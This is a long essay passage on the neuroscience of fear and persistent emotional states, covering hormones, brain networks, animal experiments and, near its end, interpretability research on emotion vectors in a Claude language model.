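Being ready to run helps the walker only if the body can supply the effort. The brain prepares the body through nerves and hormones, which work at very different speeds, so a frightened person's bodily state a few seconds after the rustle differs from their state twenty minutes later.

### From nerves to hormones

The autonomic nervous system regulates the heart, blood vessels, gut and sweat glands. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for exertion, and its parasympathetic branch mostly has the opposite effect. When the walker is frightened, the parasympathetic nerves can reduce their slowing effect on the heart within a beat or two, and the sympathetic nerves speed it up further over the next few seconds.

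In the sympathetic branch of the nervous system, separate pathways serve each organ, and the brain can use some without the others. Kreibig (2010), in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, explains that this research overturned the physiologist Walter Cannon's early twentieth-century view that the whole branch switched on at once. If it did, different emotions would have little room to affect the body differently.

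Sympathetic nerves also make the adrenal glands release adrenaline into the blood. The nerves and the adrenaline usually do different jobs, although physiologists used to treat them as a single system. The nerves make quick, precise adjustments, while adrenaline changes the body's metabolism. In some emergencies, both act strongly and reinforce each other.

Cortisol rises later because its release depends on a chain of hormones that starts in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, and ends in the adrenal glands. In *Controlling intrusive thoughts of future fears under stress*, people put through a stressful procedure had more cortisol than unstressed people 5 and 20 minutes afterwards, but not at the earlier measurements. The walker may already be home when their cortisol peaks.

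| Route | Takes effect within | Main changes | How the brain receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomic nerves | Seconds | Heart rate, blood flow, sweating | Sensory nerves carry signals back from the heart and other organs |
| Adrenaline | About a minute | More sugar in the blood, a stronger heartbeat | Mostly through the same sensory nerves, since little adrenaline passes from the blood into the brain |
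| Cortisol | Minutes | More available fuel, then slower changes in brain cells | Directly, since cortisol passes easily from the blood into the brain |

These delays may be one reason measures of stress often disagree, since someone can already feel calm while their cortisol is still rising. Andrews and Pruessner (2013), in *The Combined Propranolol/TSST Paradigm*, cite a meta-analysis that found only weak and inconsistent links between how stressed people feel and how their bodies respond.

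### A brain-wide shift under threat

Fear also changes how distant parts of the brain work together. Much of the research concerns the salience network, which responds to events that matter to a person and includes the front of the insula, part of the cingulate cortex and the amygdala. Researchers call regions a network when their activity tends to rise and fall together, and call the strength of this relationship "coupling".

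In *Stress-related noradrenergic activity prompts large-scale neural network reconfiguration*, Hermans, van Marle and colleagues (2011) scanned people's brains while they watched neutral or very distressing film clips. During the distressing clips, the salience network and several connected regions, including the thalamus, hypothalamus and midbrain, became more responsive and more strongly coupled. The change was larger in people with stronger stress responses.

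Stronger coupling suggests that the regions were exchanging more information, but the film itself could also have produced it. A horror film alternates between quiet and terrifying moments, so activity in regions that respond to threat would rise and fall together even if the regions had no influence on one another.

A second experiment helps with this problem because the researchers changed the participants' chemistry instead of the film. Some people took propranolol, which blocks one kind of receptor for adrenaline and noradrenaline. Others took metyrapone, which stops the body from making cortisol, or a placebo. According to *Noradrenergic modulation on stress-evoked salience network activity* (2017), a blog post about the paper, participants took either 40 milligrams of propranolol or two 750-milligram doses of metyrapone, and the researchers added the threat of a mild electric shock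 to raise cortisol further.

Propranolol reduced the increase in responsiveness and coupling, but metyrapone did not. The blog post adds that propranolol had no such effect on a network of visual regions, so it had not simply dampened activity across the whole brain. Erno Hermans told Medical Xpress, in *Sudden stress shifts human brain into survival mode* (2011), that cortisol builds up in the brain too slowly to start the response, whereas the locus coeruleus releases noradrenaline there directly.

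The experiment doesn't show where noradrenaline had its effect. Propranolol enters the brain, but it also slows the heart, so the salience network might have responded less because of weaker signals from the body. Repeating the experiment with a similar drug that hardly enters the brain would help locate the effect. If the coupling increased as much with that drug as with a placebo, noradrenaline would have to be acting in the brain.

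Raising noradrenaline doesn't seem to be enough to produce the shift. In *No changes in triple network engagement following (combined) noradrenergic and glucocorticoid stimulation*, Lipka, Rosada and colleagues (2023) gave 165 healthy men yohimbine (which stimulates noradrenaline release), a form of cortisol, both, or neither. They found no change within the salience network or two other large networks. In *Effects of stress-related neuromodulators on amygdala and hippocampus resting state functional connectivity*, yohimbine raised a marker of noradrenaline in saliva but, contrary to the researchers' expectation, did not strengthen the amygdala's coupling with the salience network.

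The people who took yohimbine were not watching anything frightening. If noradrenaline strengthens signals that are already strong, as Mather and colleagues propose, it may have had no signal of danger to strengthen. Or the drug may have produced a weaker or slower surge than a real fright does. Giving yohimbine before a neutral film and before a frightening one would test the first explanation, which predicts a larger effect during the frightening film.

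### Control returns as the response subsides

In 2014, Hermans and others proposed that the brain responds to stress in two phases. *Disrupted upregulation of salience network connectivity during acute stress* describes the first, in which noradrenaline, dopamine and related chemicals make the brain highly alert and strengthen the salience network. About an hour later, according to *Brain mineralocorticoid and glucocorticoid receptor balance in neuroendocrine regulation*, cortisol acts through its receptors to shift resources towards the executive control network, which supports planning and deliberate attention.

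Under this proposal, the slow cortisol response would help end the emergency and let the walker think about what happened, rather than help them escape. This could also explain why some experiments find that stress impairs self-control and others don't. *Acute stress improves the effectivity of cognitive emotion regulation in men* describes an earlier study in which stress made people worse at controlling their fear. The impairment was related to a marker of sympathetic activity, but not to cortisol. An experiment's result may therefore depend on when people are tested.

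There is some evidence of a later change in the brain. Broeders, Schoonheim and colleagues, in *Dorsal attention network centrality increases during recovery from acute stress exposure*, found that a network for directing attention became more central to the brain's connections as healthy people recovered, and that this was related to their cortisol response. But the proposal concerns a different network, and the correlation doesn't show that cortisol caused the change. The review *How the Acute Psychosocial Stress Response Ends* calls the evidence on network recovery preliminary.

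*Dynamic Shifts in Large-Scale Brain Network Balance As a Function of Arousal* reports that the salience and control networks were most closely coordinated at moderate arousal, so it may also be too simple to say that the first displaces the second. A slightly nervous walker might therefore plan a route home better than a bored one, and a terrified walker might do worse than either.

### Whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern

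If the brain can adjust each organ separately, it could give fear, anger and sadness different patterns of bodily response. Kreibig reviewed 134 publications on experiments that induced emotions in healthy people, and concluded that emotions differ considerably in their bodily effects, provided that researchers distinguish subtypes of each emotion.

Fear and anger had many effects in common, including a faster heart. They differed in peripheral resistance, which is how hard it is for blood to flow through the vessels. Resistance usually rose in anger and fell in fear, and fear was the only emotion in the review in which it fell. Many studies would have missed this difference, because average blood pressure depends on both resistance and the amount of blood the heart pumps:

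blood pressure ≈ blood pumped per minute × resistance

Suppose an angry person's heart pumps the usual amount of blood while resistance in the blood vessels rises by 20%, and a frightened person's heart pumps 50% more while resistance falls by 20%. Blood pressure rises by 20% in both (1 × 1.2 and 1.5 × 0.8), so you could not tell them apart by blood pressure alone.

One weakness of Kreibig's review is that it identified the typical response by counting how many studies found a rise, a fall or no change, without giving larger studies more weight. A direction qualified if most studies, and at least three, reported it. If five studies each report either a rise or a fall, at least three must agree, so one direction will always qualify, even if the emotion has no effect and the results are due to chance.

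*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 202 studies, measured the size of emotions' effects on the body. Emotions affected the body, with 59.4% of the autonomic measures showing an average increase, but the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied a good deal between studies, and the method of inducing it, such as a film or an imagined scene, explained little of the variation.

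The researchers then trained classifiers to sort the results into five emotions and a neutral state, in case the differences lay in combinations of measures. The classifiers recognised anger fairly well, but they also labelled other emotions as anger nearly as often. The test was hard to pass because few studies had measured everything, so the researchers had to estimate more than half the values.

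The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For example, Siegel and colleagues looked for a pattern common to all disgust, whereas Kreibig found that the heart tends to speed up when people are disgusted by contamination and slow down when they are disgusted by injuries. If these changes were 4 beats a minute in each direction, they would average to zero and leave a lot of unexplained variation. Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence against a single bodily pattern for each broad emotion, but weaker evidence against patterns for subtypes.

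Newer work has derived the patterns from the bodily data. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* looked for recurring combinations of bodily responses in healthy older adults while they watched clips intended to arouse five emotions. Some combinations appeared more often during certain clips than others. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness or the order itself might explain some of these differences.

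### A body that fits the action

Relying on subtypes is a problem for the claim that each emotion has a bodily pattern. In Kreibig's review, fear usually sped up the heart, but fear of an imminent threat slowed it. If every exception becomes a subtype, something more specific than "fear" predicts the bodily response, and a good candidate is what the person is about to do.

The table gives a simplified, made-up example.

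| Emotion | Action | What the body has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Hide from an attacker | Keep still and quiet |
| Fear | Run from an attacker | Supply the legs with blood and oxygen |
| Anger | Chase the teenagers in the bushes | Supply the legs with blood and oxygen |
| Anger | Write to the teenagers' parents | Very little |

The two people who run need much the same from their bodies, although one is afraid and the other is angry, while the two frightened people need nearly opposite things. A body could therefore respond appropriately every time and still show no pattern for fear or anger. Siegel and colleagues predicted this kind of variation because they think autonomic changes meet the energy needs of current or expected action.

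Their opponents also link the body to action. Gerhard Stemmler, as Kreibig describes his view, thinks that emotions have distinct goals and so need distinct bodily preparations. In support, similar autonomic activity occurs in experimentally paralysed animals, so movement can't cause all of it. Kreibig's own results often fit this view too. For example, people feeling relief, contentment or sadness about a loss have nothing left to do, and their skin's electrical conductance, which depends on sweating, tends to fall.

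The disagreement is then about whether the emotion still predicts the bodily response once we know the action. An experimenter could make people either afraid or angry and have each group prepare either to sprint or to stand still. The frightened and angry sprinters should have the same bodily response if only the action matters, but the resistance in their blood vessels should still differ if the emotion matters too. This would be a better test than more studies that show people films without specifying an action to prepare for.

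### Speeding up a mouse's heart

In the nineteenth century, William James proposed that the body's influence on the brain is essential to emotion, and that what we feel in an emotion is our perception of the body's changes. His proposal is hard to test because most ways of speeding up the heart, such as stimulant drugs, also affect other organs or the brain.

Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, found a way to control the heart alone. They used a virus to add a light-sensitive protein to the heart muscle cells of mice, and fitted the mice with vests containing a small lamp. Flashes through the skin made the heart beat 900 times a minute for half a second every two seconds. The mice could move around freely, and their hearts returned to normal as soon as the light went off.

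The fast heartbeat did not seem unpleasant in itself. When it occurred on only one side of a box, the mice spent as much time there as on the other side. But they were more cautious in places that mice find risky. On a raised maze with walled and exposed arms, they spent less time in the exposed arms than mice without the protein, and they avoided the centre of an open arena.

A task in which thirsty mice pressed a lever for water shows the same dependence on context more precisely. With no risk of a shock, pacing their hearts did not affect their pressing. When 10% of presses brought a mild shock instead of water, the paced mice pressed much more slowly, and three of the eight gave up before the end. Mice without the protein carried on as usual, and pressed less only when the researchers raised the proportion of shocks to 30%.

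The pacing also increased activity in the posterior insula, which receives signals from the internal organs. When the researchers suppressed this region, all six paced mice finished the task despite the shocks, compared with one of six paced mice whose insula was left active. Suppressing part of the prefrontal cortex didn't have this effect. Suppressing the insula didn't make unpaced mice bolder, so it apparently blocked the effect of the heartbeat rather than reducing anxiety in general.

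I find this convincing evidence that the body can influence how an animal responds to danger, but not that it does so in the same way during ordinary fear. A mouse's heart doesn't naturally reach 900 beats a minute, and pacing at 660, within the normal range, had no effect. The effect at 900 might also have come from a change in blood pressure, though Hsueh and colleagues think this is unlikely because drugs that lower blood pressure tend to reduce anxiety or leave it unchanged.

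A racing heart made the mice more cautious where there was some danger, but it did not make a safe box frightening, so it can't replace an appraisal of the situation. The result fits neither a purely bodily theory of emotion nor one in which the body only responds to the brain. For the walker, a pounding heart might make an ambiguous rustle more alarming, which would then keep the heart pounding.

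### Whether the second function needs a body

One view is that a system without a body can't be reorganised in the way an emotion reorganises a creature. Many of fear's effects are bodily, and its effects on attention and motivation serve a creature that could get hurt. Hsueh and colleagues' experiment supports part of this view, since a signal from the heart altered what the mice were willing to do. They conclude that understanding how emotional states arise requires considering the cells of the body and the brain together.

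*Emotion and the Autonomic Nervous System* (Mendes, 2016) quotes James as expressly considering only emotions with "a distinct bodily expression". Because his theory sets other emotions aside from the start, it can't show that they are impossible, so it offers less support here than one might expect.

Goldenberg and Gross hold the opposing view that the body is one way to carry out the function. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly allows that two systems could share an organisation while differing in what they are made of and how they are connected to a body. It adds that sharing an organisation is a weaker relation than being in the same state.

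Goldenberg and Gross's example of a frightened crowd shows that an emotion could be spread across many bodies, but not that it could exist without any. Every member of the crowd has a body, and the crowd's attention may well narrow because their hearts are racing.

The mouse experiment may support them better. Suppressing the insula largely removed the effect on behaviour even though the heart was still racing, so the behaviour seems to have depended on the signal that reached the brain. Something other than a heart could in principle supply a signal with the same effects, provided it made the system more cautious only when there was a risk.

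Whether that would be enough depends on what the second function includes. Goldenberg and Gross count the body's preparation for action as part of fear. If that preparation is essential, a system without a body fails by definition. But they seem to mean that the body is one of several systems an emotion can reorganise, in which case a body is unnecessary. I think this reading is better because it lets us investigate whether a system without a heart or hormones has another process that changes how its parts work together.

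## How long an emotional state lasts and what sustains it

Suppose the walker has run from the bushes and is now standing under a street lamp. The rustling has stopped, but the walker still feels tense, keeps looking back and jumps when a car door slams. A reflex such as a flinch would have been over in a second. In *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, the neuroscientists Anderson and Adolphs (2014) treat this persistence as a key difference between emotional behaviour and reflexes.

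Persistence is useful in an emotion such as fear because danger often outlasts the signs of it. An attacker who has gone quiet may still be there. But someone who stays ready to run can't sleep or think about much else, so the state also has to end. How long it should last depends on the danger. If attackers leave at a constant rate and stay for 20 seconds on average, only about 5% are still there after a minute, so nearly all of an hour of fear would be wasted.

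### Looking for emotional states in other species

Anderson and Adolphs wanted a way to recognise emotional states in animals whose bodies and brains are very different from ours. They proposed looking for four properties, which they call "emotion primitives".

| Property | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | The state varies in intensity, and behaviour may change in kind as it grows | An octopus camouflages itself from a distant threat, but squirts ink and shoots away from a close one |
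| Valence | Opposite states produce opposite behaviour | A worm approaches some smells and withdraws from others |
| Persistence | The state outlasts its trigger | Flies stay restless after repeated puffs of air |
| Generalisation | The state changes responses to other things | Honeybees that have just had a vigorous shaking respond to an ambiguous smell as if it were bad news |

Persistence alone isn't enough to identify an emotional state, since a stairwell light on a timer also stays on after someone presses the switch. Of the four properties, generalisation is the closest to Goldenberg and Gross's second function, because it requires the state to affect how the animal deals with something other than what triggered it.

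Scherer and many other psychologists count bodily changes and feelings as parts of an emotion, but Anderson and Adolphs think the emotion is a state of the central nervous system that causes all of them in parallel. They use the fly's daily clock to show how to test this. When researchers altered the genes that run the clock, many daily rhythms changed together, but altering a gene involved in only one rhythm left the others unchanged. Interfering with a central emotional state should likewise change many responses at once. Checking whether it does is a more direct test than measuring how closely feelings, behaviour and heart rate rise and fall together.

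### A state that fills and drains

The simplest mechanism for persistence is a leaky integrator, which works like a bucket with a hole in it. Each event adds some water, and the fuller the bucket, the faster it drains. If nothing more is added,

level after t seconds = starting level × e^(−t/τ)

where τ, the time constant, is the time the level takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. If τ is 20 seconds, 14% of the state remains after 40 seconds and 5% after 60.

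A leaky integrator also makes the state scalable. If each event adds 1 unit and events come every 5 seconds, the level eventually peaks at about 4.5 after each event. If they come once a minute, it never gets much above 1. Anderson and Adolphs suggest that persistence may therefore be a by-product of how neurons add up signals over time.

Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state*, looked for a persistent state in fruit flies by repeatedly passing a shadow over them in an enclosed arena. The flies moved faster, hopped and occasionally froze. These responses grew with the number of shadows, and the increases in speed and hopping persisted. The shadows also drove feeding flies off their food. They stayed away for several seconds, according to Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?*, and longer after more shadows.

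A fixed escape reflex should delay a fly's return to food by the same amount however many shadows have passed. A leaky integrator, whose level rises with each shadow and then decays, predicts a longer delay after more shadows, though not in proportion to their number. For example, if each shadow adds 1 unit, the decay time constant τ is 20 seconds, and the fly returns once the level falls to 0.5, it would return 14 seconds after a single shadow. After ten shadows a second apart, it would return 56 seconds after the last one, which is only four times as long.

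Gibson and colleagues found that a model of this kind could describe the flies' behaviour. More shadows might have caused the delay simply by scattering the flies further from the food, but the persistent rise in speed is harder to explain that way. More recently, *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* reported that the longer flies were isolated or exposed to mechanical shock, the more their later movements in an open arena changed.

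### A circuit that holds its level

A leaky integrator always decays back to zero, but a perfect one would stay at whatever level the last event left it. Neuroscientists call a circuit that does this a line attractor. It behaves like a marble in a long, level gutter, which stays where it is put along the gutter but rolls back down if pushed up the side. In an emotional state, the position along the gutter would represent intensity.

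Neurons can hold a level by exciting one another. If activity would fade with time constant τ without feedback, and feedback replaces a share w of what leaks away, then

time constant of the circuit = τ / (1 − w)

If τ is a tenth of a second, the circuit's time constant is 50 seconds when w is 0.998 and 100 seconds when w is 0.999. At exactly 1, the activity lasts forever, and above 1 it keeps growing. A circuit built from fast signals therefore needs very precise tuning to stay active for a minute.

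In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) found signs of a line attractor in a small area of the mouse hypothalamus. Earlier experiments had shown that stimulating certain neurons there makes mice attack and that silencing them stops attacks. But few of these neurons are active specifically during an attack, so the researchers modelled how the combined activity of many neurons changed while male mice dealt with intruders in their cages.

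In the six mice examined most closely, one pattern of activity faded far more slowly than the rest, with an estimated time constant of over 100 seconds. On a scale from 0 to 1, this activity averaged 0.30 when a mouse sniffed an intruder, 0.66 when the mouse mounted the intruder to assert dominance, and 0.82 when the mouse attacked. Individual attacks lasted about 5 seconds, but the activity stayed high in the pauses between them.

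When the researchers removed one intruder and introduced another 30 to 60 seconds later, the newcomer briefly pushed the activity off the line, but the activity then returned to nearly the same point, like the marble. The attractor was only approximate, because activity faded over tens of seconds after an intruder was removed.

Mice whose neural activity faded more slowly spent more time attacking, and differences in the time constant accounted for 77% of the variation in attack time among 14 mice. This could mean that a more persistent state makes a mouse more aggressive. But the researchers estimated the time constant from recordings of the same encounters, so long fights might have made the activity look more persistent. The brain area might also have been responding to continuing signals from elsewhere, rather than sustaining the activity itself.

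### Pushing the marble

In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) stimulated individual neurons with light to test whether the circuit sustains its own activity. The method required keeping each mouse's head still, so the mice couldn't fight. But the same slow pattern appears when a mouse watches other mice fight, so the test was still possible.

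The researchers identified the neurons that contributed most to the pattern. They then removed the fighting mice and used light to stimulate five of these neurons for 2 seconds at a time, 20 seconds apart. Activity rose with each of the first three pulses and only partly faded in between. Neurons that the light hadn't targeted also became more active. Stimulating five neurons from a faster pattern pushed the activity off the line, but it soon returned. If the researchers had already moved the activity along the line, it returned to the new position.

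These results are good evidence that the circuit can hold a level of activity. A lingering smell of the other mice can't explain why activity rose in steps with the pulses of light. Stronger connections among the slow neurons also went with a longer time constant. The researchers measured these connections with light after the fights were over, so longer fights are less likely to have produced the correlation.

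Their computer models suggest how the circuit works without precise tuning. Models with only fast signals could not match both the observed persistence and the observed density of connections, but a model that combined slow signals, lasting about 20 seconds, with fast inhibition could. In the formula above, if τ is 20 seconds, feedback has to replace only 60% of the leak to give the circuit a time constant of 50 seconds, so small errors in tuning matter much less.

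A circuit's persistence may also change over time. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (Liu, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar attractor in female mice that appears and disappears with the reproductive cycle.

But moving the activity along the line did not visibly change the behaviour of Vinograd and colleagues' mice. The experiment shows that the circuit holds a level, but it doesn't show that a higher level makes a mouse more aggressive. Researchers could test this by moving the activity up the line in a mouse that is free to fight and seeing whether it attacks a later intruder sooner. To show reorganisation in Goldenberg and Gross's sense, they would also have to find changes in other systems, such as a faster heartbeat or less interest in food.

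### Puffs of air and ketamine

Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience in humans*, looked for persistent activity throughout the brain, not just in the hypothalamus, in both people and mice. They puffed air at the eye, which causes a fast, reflexive blink and then a slower, partial closing of the eye that they took to be an emotional response. This let them compare a reflex and an emotional response to the same event.

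They first tested four healthy volunteers, once with saline and once with ketamine, a drug that can make people feel detached from what is happening to them. The volunteers found the puffs unpleasant with saline. With ketamine, they still noticed the puffs and blinked, but largely stopped finding them unpleasant, and their later eye closure shrank. The people whose eye closure shrank most also had the largest drop in unpleasantness, though four people are too few to establish a correlation.

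Mice showed the same two stages. Over eight puffs, their eyes closed further and further, then reopened slowly. The puffs also made them seek rewards less for a while, which suggests the state affected more than their eyes. Ketamine greatly reduced the late closure. Buprenorphine, a painkiller, and diazepam, a sedative, did not separate the two stages in the same way, so ketamine's effect doesn't seem to be ordinary pain relief or sedation.

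Recordings from thousands of neurons in the mice showed that each puff caused a rapid response across much of the brain. Some activity lasted longer, especially in frontal regions. A combined pattern of activity built up over the series of puffs and took tens of seconds to fade. Under ketamine, each puff still caused the initial rise, but the activity no longer built up.

The researchers could reproduce this in a model by shortening only the time constant, τ, of the persistent stage. The bucket example shows why that might be enough. If an event adds 1 unit every 5 seconds, cutting τ from 20 seconds to 2 lowers the eventual peak from about 4.5 units to 1.1, even though each event still adds 1 unit.

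The researchers also recorded from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Sixteen received the puffs, but the researchers analysed only seven. They excluded two who had received ketamine in a different way, and seven who did not show both a clear reduction in late eye closure under ketamine and a clear recovery afterwards. In the remaining seven, persistent brain activity also fell under ketamine and then recovered. Selecting patients this way makes sense for studying what happens in the brain when the response changes, but it can't show how often ketamine changes the response.

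Ketamine also shortened the mice's persistent brain response to a neutral tone, and it made spontaneous brain activity fade faster in both species. It therefore seems to make many kinds of brain activity persist for less time, not just responses to unpleasant events. Persistent activity may be necessary for an emotional state, but it isn't specific to emotional states.

### Whether things are getting better

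Moods last longer than other emotional states. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) proposes that a mood tracks whether outcomes are getting better or worse. Good surprises improve it and bad ones lower it. A good mood then makes later rewards seem better than they are, and a bad mood makes them seem worse.

This bias can speed up learning. Suppose an animal expects 10 fruits from each tree, but a wet spring has raised every tree's yield to 20. Each time the animal visits a tree, it corrects its expectation for that tree by a fifth of the difference, so its first visit raises the expectation to 12. If good surprises at other trees have already put it in a good mood, 20 fruits may seem like 25, and its expectation rises to 13. It adjusts faster because its mood carries over what it learned at the other trees.

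The mood has to end once expectations match the actual rewards. If 20 fruits kept seeming like 25, the animal would eventually expect 25 and be disappointed every time. The theory therefore predicts that someone whose life has been very good for years should be in a fairly neutral mood, while someone whose bad situation is improving may be cheerful.

There is good evidence that surprises affect how happy people feel. In a gambling game that 18,420 people played on their phones, happiness depended on whether people did better than they expected, rather than on their total winnings. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* also found that surprises affected momentary happiness more than expected winnings did. But these studies measured changes in happiness over minutes, and a mood can last for days.

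To test how mood affects later judgements, experimenters had people play slot machines before and after a wheel-of-fortune draw that won or lost them $7. The two sets of machines paid out at similar rates. People who won the draw later preferred the machines they had played after it, while people who lost preferred those they had played before it. Because the draw had nothing to do with the machines, this is a clear case of an emotional state affecting how people evaluate something else. But the result comes from people who described themselves as emotionally unstable. If the bias is a normal aid to learning, it should also appear, perhaps more weakly, in people with steadier moods.

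Eldar and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could contribute to mood disorders. A bad mood makes outcomes seem worse, which causes more disappointment and lowers the mood further. The decline stops when expectations are as low as outcomes seem. Ordinary outcomes then come as good surprises and may start a cycle in the other direction. If the bias is strong enough, mood could swing back and forth even if the person's circumstances don't change.

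### Whether a persistent defensive state is an emotion

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux objects to calling the states in these animals emotions. Circuits that detect threats and organise defences help an animal survive, but they could do so without the animal feeling anything. In everyday language, fear is a feeling, and researchers can assess feelings only by asking people about them. On this view, the flies in the shadow experiment were in a persistent defensive state, but calling it fear implies that they felt something, which nobody has shown.

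Anderson and Adolphs reply that neuroscientists have learned a great deal about vision from animals without settling whether those animals have conscious visual experiences, and can study emotion the same way. In their account, a central state causes both defensive behaviour and, in humans at least, feelings, so whether flies feel anything is a separate question. William Gibson, who led the fly study, likewise told Caltech that the work can't determine whether flies have feelings.

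Part of this disagreement is about the word "emotion". The review *Animal emotion* calls definitions like Anderson and Adolphs's prescriptive because they stipulate what counts as an emotion, and points out that different stipulations lead to different answers about which animals have emotions. Anderson and Adolphs's definition can include a great many animals. *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode* suggests that even a worm's response to a shock may reflect a form of emotion, partly because the worm keeps fleeing after the shock and ignores food. Hunger also persists, varies in intensity, is unpleasant and changes how an animal responds to other things. Anderson and Adolphs allow that computers might one day have approximations of such states, so researchers could look for persistence in a language model too.

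However we define emotion, LeDoux's objection also matters in practice, because a drug that shortens a defensive state in mice might not make people feel less frightened. Its effect on people's fear depends on whether one state causes both the behaviour and the feeling. There is a little evidence that one does, since ketamine reduced both late eye closure and reported unpleasantness in Kauvar and colleagues' volunteers. But ketamine affects much of the brain and could have changed the two separately. If another drug reduced late eye closure in people but left the puffs just as unpleasant, that would suggest the behaviour and the feeling have at least partly separate causes.

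## Whether a language model's emotion representations interpret situations

If researchers can look for emotional states in flies without settling what flies feel, they can do the same in a language model. Interpreting situations is the easier of Goldenberg and Gross's two functions to test, because an experimenter can change one word of a prompt and see what changes inside the model. Anthropic ran such tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 using what it calls emotion vectors, each a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept.

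### Building a vector from 1,200 stories

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, and these lists are the model's internal activity. Early layers mostly reflect the token itself, while later ones also reflect the text before it.

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, such as "afraid", "grateful" and "smug". For each word, they had Claude write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a grandmother's ring turning up in a pawn shop. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story about fear had to convey it through what the character did, thought and sensed. The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activity, leaving out the first 49 tokens of each story because the emotion might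 not yet be apparent.

The averages for different emotions have a lot in common, since they all come from short English stories by the same author. To remove the common part, the researchers subtracted the average for all the emotions:

emotion vector = average activity for one emotion − average activity for all emotions

The table shows the calculation for an imaginary model that has only three emotions and two numbers per token.

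| Emotion | Average activity | Average for all three | Emotion vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid | (6, 3) | (5, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Angry | (6, 1) | (5, 2) | (1, −1) |
| Calm | (3, 2) | (5, 2) | (−2, 0) |

Suppose a new passage produces activity of (7, 5), which differs from the overall average by (2, 3). The cosine between this difference and the "afraid" vector is .98, while the cosine with the "angry" vector is −.20. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The passage therefore activates the "afraid" vector. Finally, the researchers removed from every vector the main directions in which activity varied during emotionally neutral conversations.

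This method produces a direction for any word on the list, whether or not the model itself divides up situations that way. Anthropic acknowledges that it would also work for hunger or physical soreness. The existence of 171 vectors is therefore weak evidence of anything like emotion, and the case for it depends on when the vectors become active.

### Nearly the same words, different meanings

To test whether emotion vectors interpret situations or respond only to emotional language, the researchers used prompts that were almost identical but meant different things. In one example, a user feels great because a dose of Tylenol has taken all their pain away, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which is life-threatening. Early layers showed no systematic difference between the two versions. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more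 active for the larger dose, especially just before the model's reply. The user is equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector was not just reflecting the user's mood.

In another prompt, a user says that their marriage has been going either really well or really badly, then that they are throwing a big anniversary party. The party sentence is the same in both versions, and early layers responded to it similarly. In later layers, the "happy" vector stayed more active when the marriage was going well.

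The later layers also handled negation. In the early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion activated its vector about equally, but in the late layers the activation for "not feeling" was almost zero. When a text described two people with different emotions and then mentioned one person again, the vector for that person's emotion became active again, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

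The model also separates the user's emotions from those of the Assistant, the character it plays in conversation. The researchers wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ, including one from a user who has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. A vector's activity at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with its activity just before the reply (.11). Its activity during the reply correlated more strongly with its activity just before the reply (.87) than with its activity at the end of the user's message (.59).

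These results come from small sets of prompts, but they are hard to explain without some interpretation of context. The tests differ in how closely they resemble appraisal. The painkiller test resembles it less because it changes the event itself, and even a smoke alarm responds differently to different amounts of smoke. The party test is closer because the event stays the same while its meaning for the couple changes. A more demanding test would vary only what someone wants. For example, the prompts could describe a positive pregnancy test for someone who has been trying to conceive for years and for someone who never wanted children.

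### Whether the vectors are too consistent

Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude detects emotional significance flexibly. They object that it has one consistent vector for each emotion, while human brain activity during the same emotion varies between people and from one instance to the next. To them, a consistent fear vector looks like "a learned semantic representation" rather than a flexible emotional process.

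Anthropic would largely accept that description, since it too says that the vectors represent concepts. But the vectors' consistency is poor evidence for it, because averaging produces a consistent vector even when activity varies widely from story to story. Suppose some measure of activity averages 1 across fear stories, with a standard deviation of 10. About 46% of the stories would then fall below zero, but the average of 1,200 stories would still be between about 0.4 and 1.6 in 95% of repeated samples.

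*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) tested how stable such averages are by building 171 vectors in each of six versions of a model, then rebuilding them from random resamples of the same stories. The pattern of similarities among the vectors hardly changed, with agreement of at least .9976 in 95% of comparisons, where 1 means identical. This shows that 1,200 stories are enough for a stable average, but it doesn't show that any two fear stories produce similar activity. Brain classifiers have the same problem, because they can sort episodes correctly using a pattern that appears in no single episode.

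Variation within one person across many occasions is also a better comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors than variation between people, because every conversation with the model uses the same trained network. The closest human evidence comes from comparing fear of spiders, heights and social threats in the same people. An equivalent test for a model would build separate fear vectors from stories about each kind of threat and measure how much the vectors differ.

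Some evidence suggests that a model's emotion vectors depend on circumstances. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared 21 emotions in twelve models. It had the models read third-person descriptions because role-play and first-person writing can shift the direction researchers find for an emotion. A single "fear vector" may therefore miss differences between when a model reads about a frightened character and when it speaks as one.

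More fundamentally, the objection conflates whether the same event can produce different emotions with whether the same emotion can have different neural patterns. A fixed fear vector could still be part of a context-sensitive process if the context determines when it becomes active, as it did in the painkiller test.

### What other models have in common

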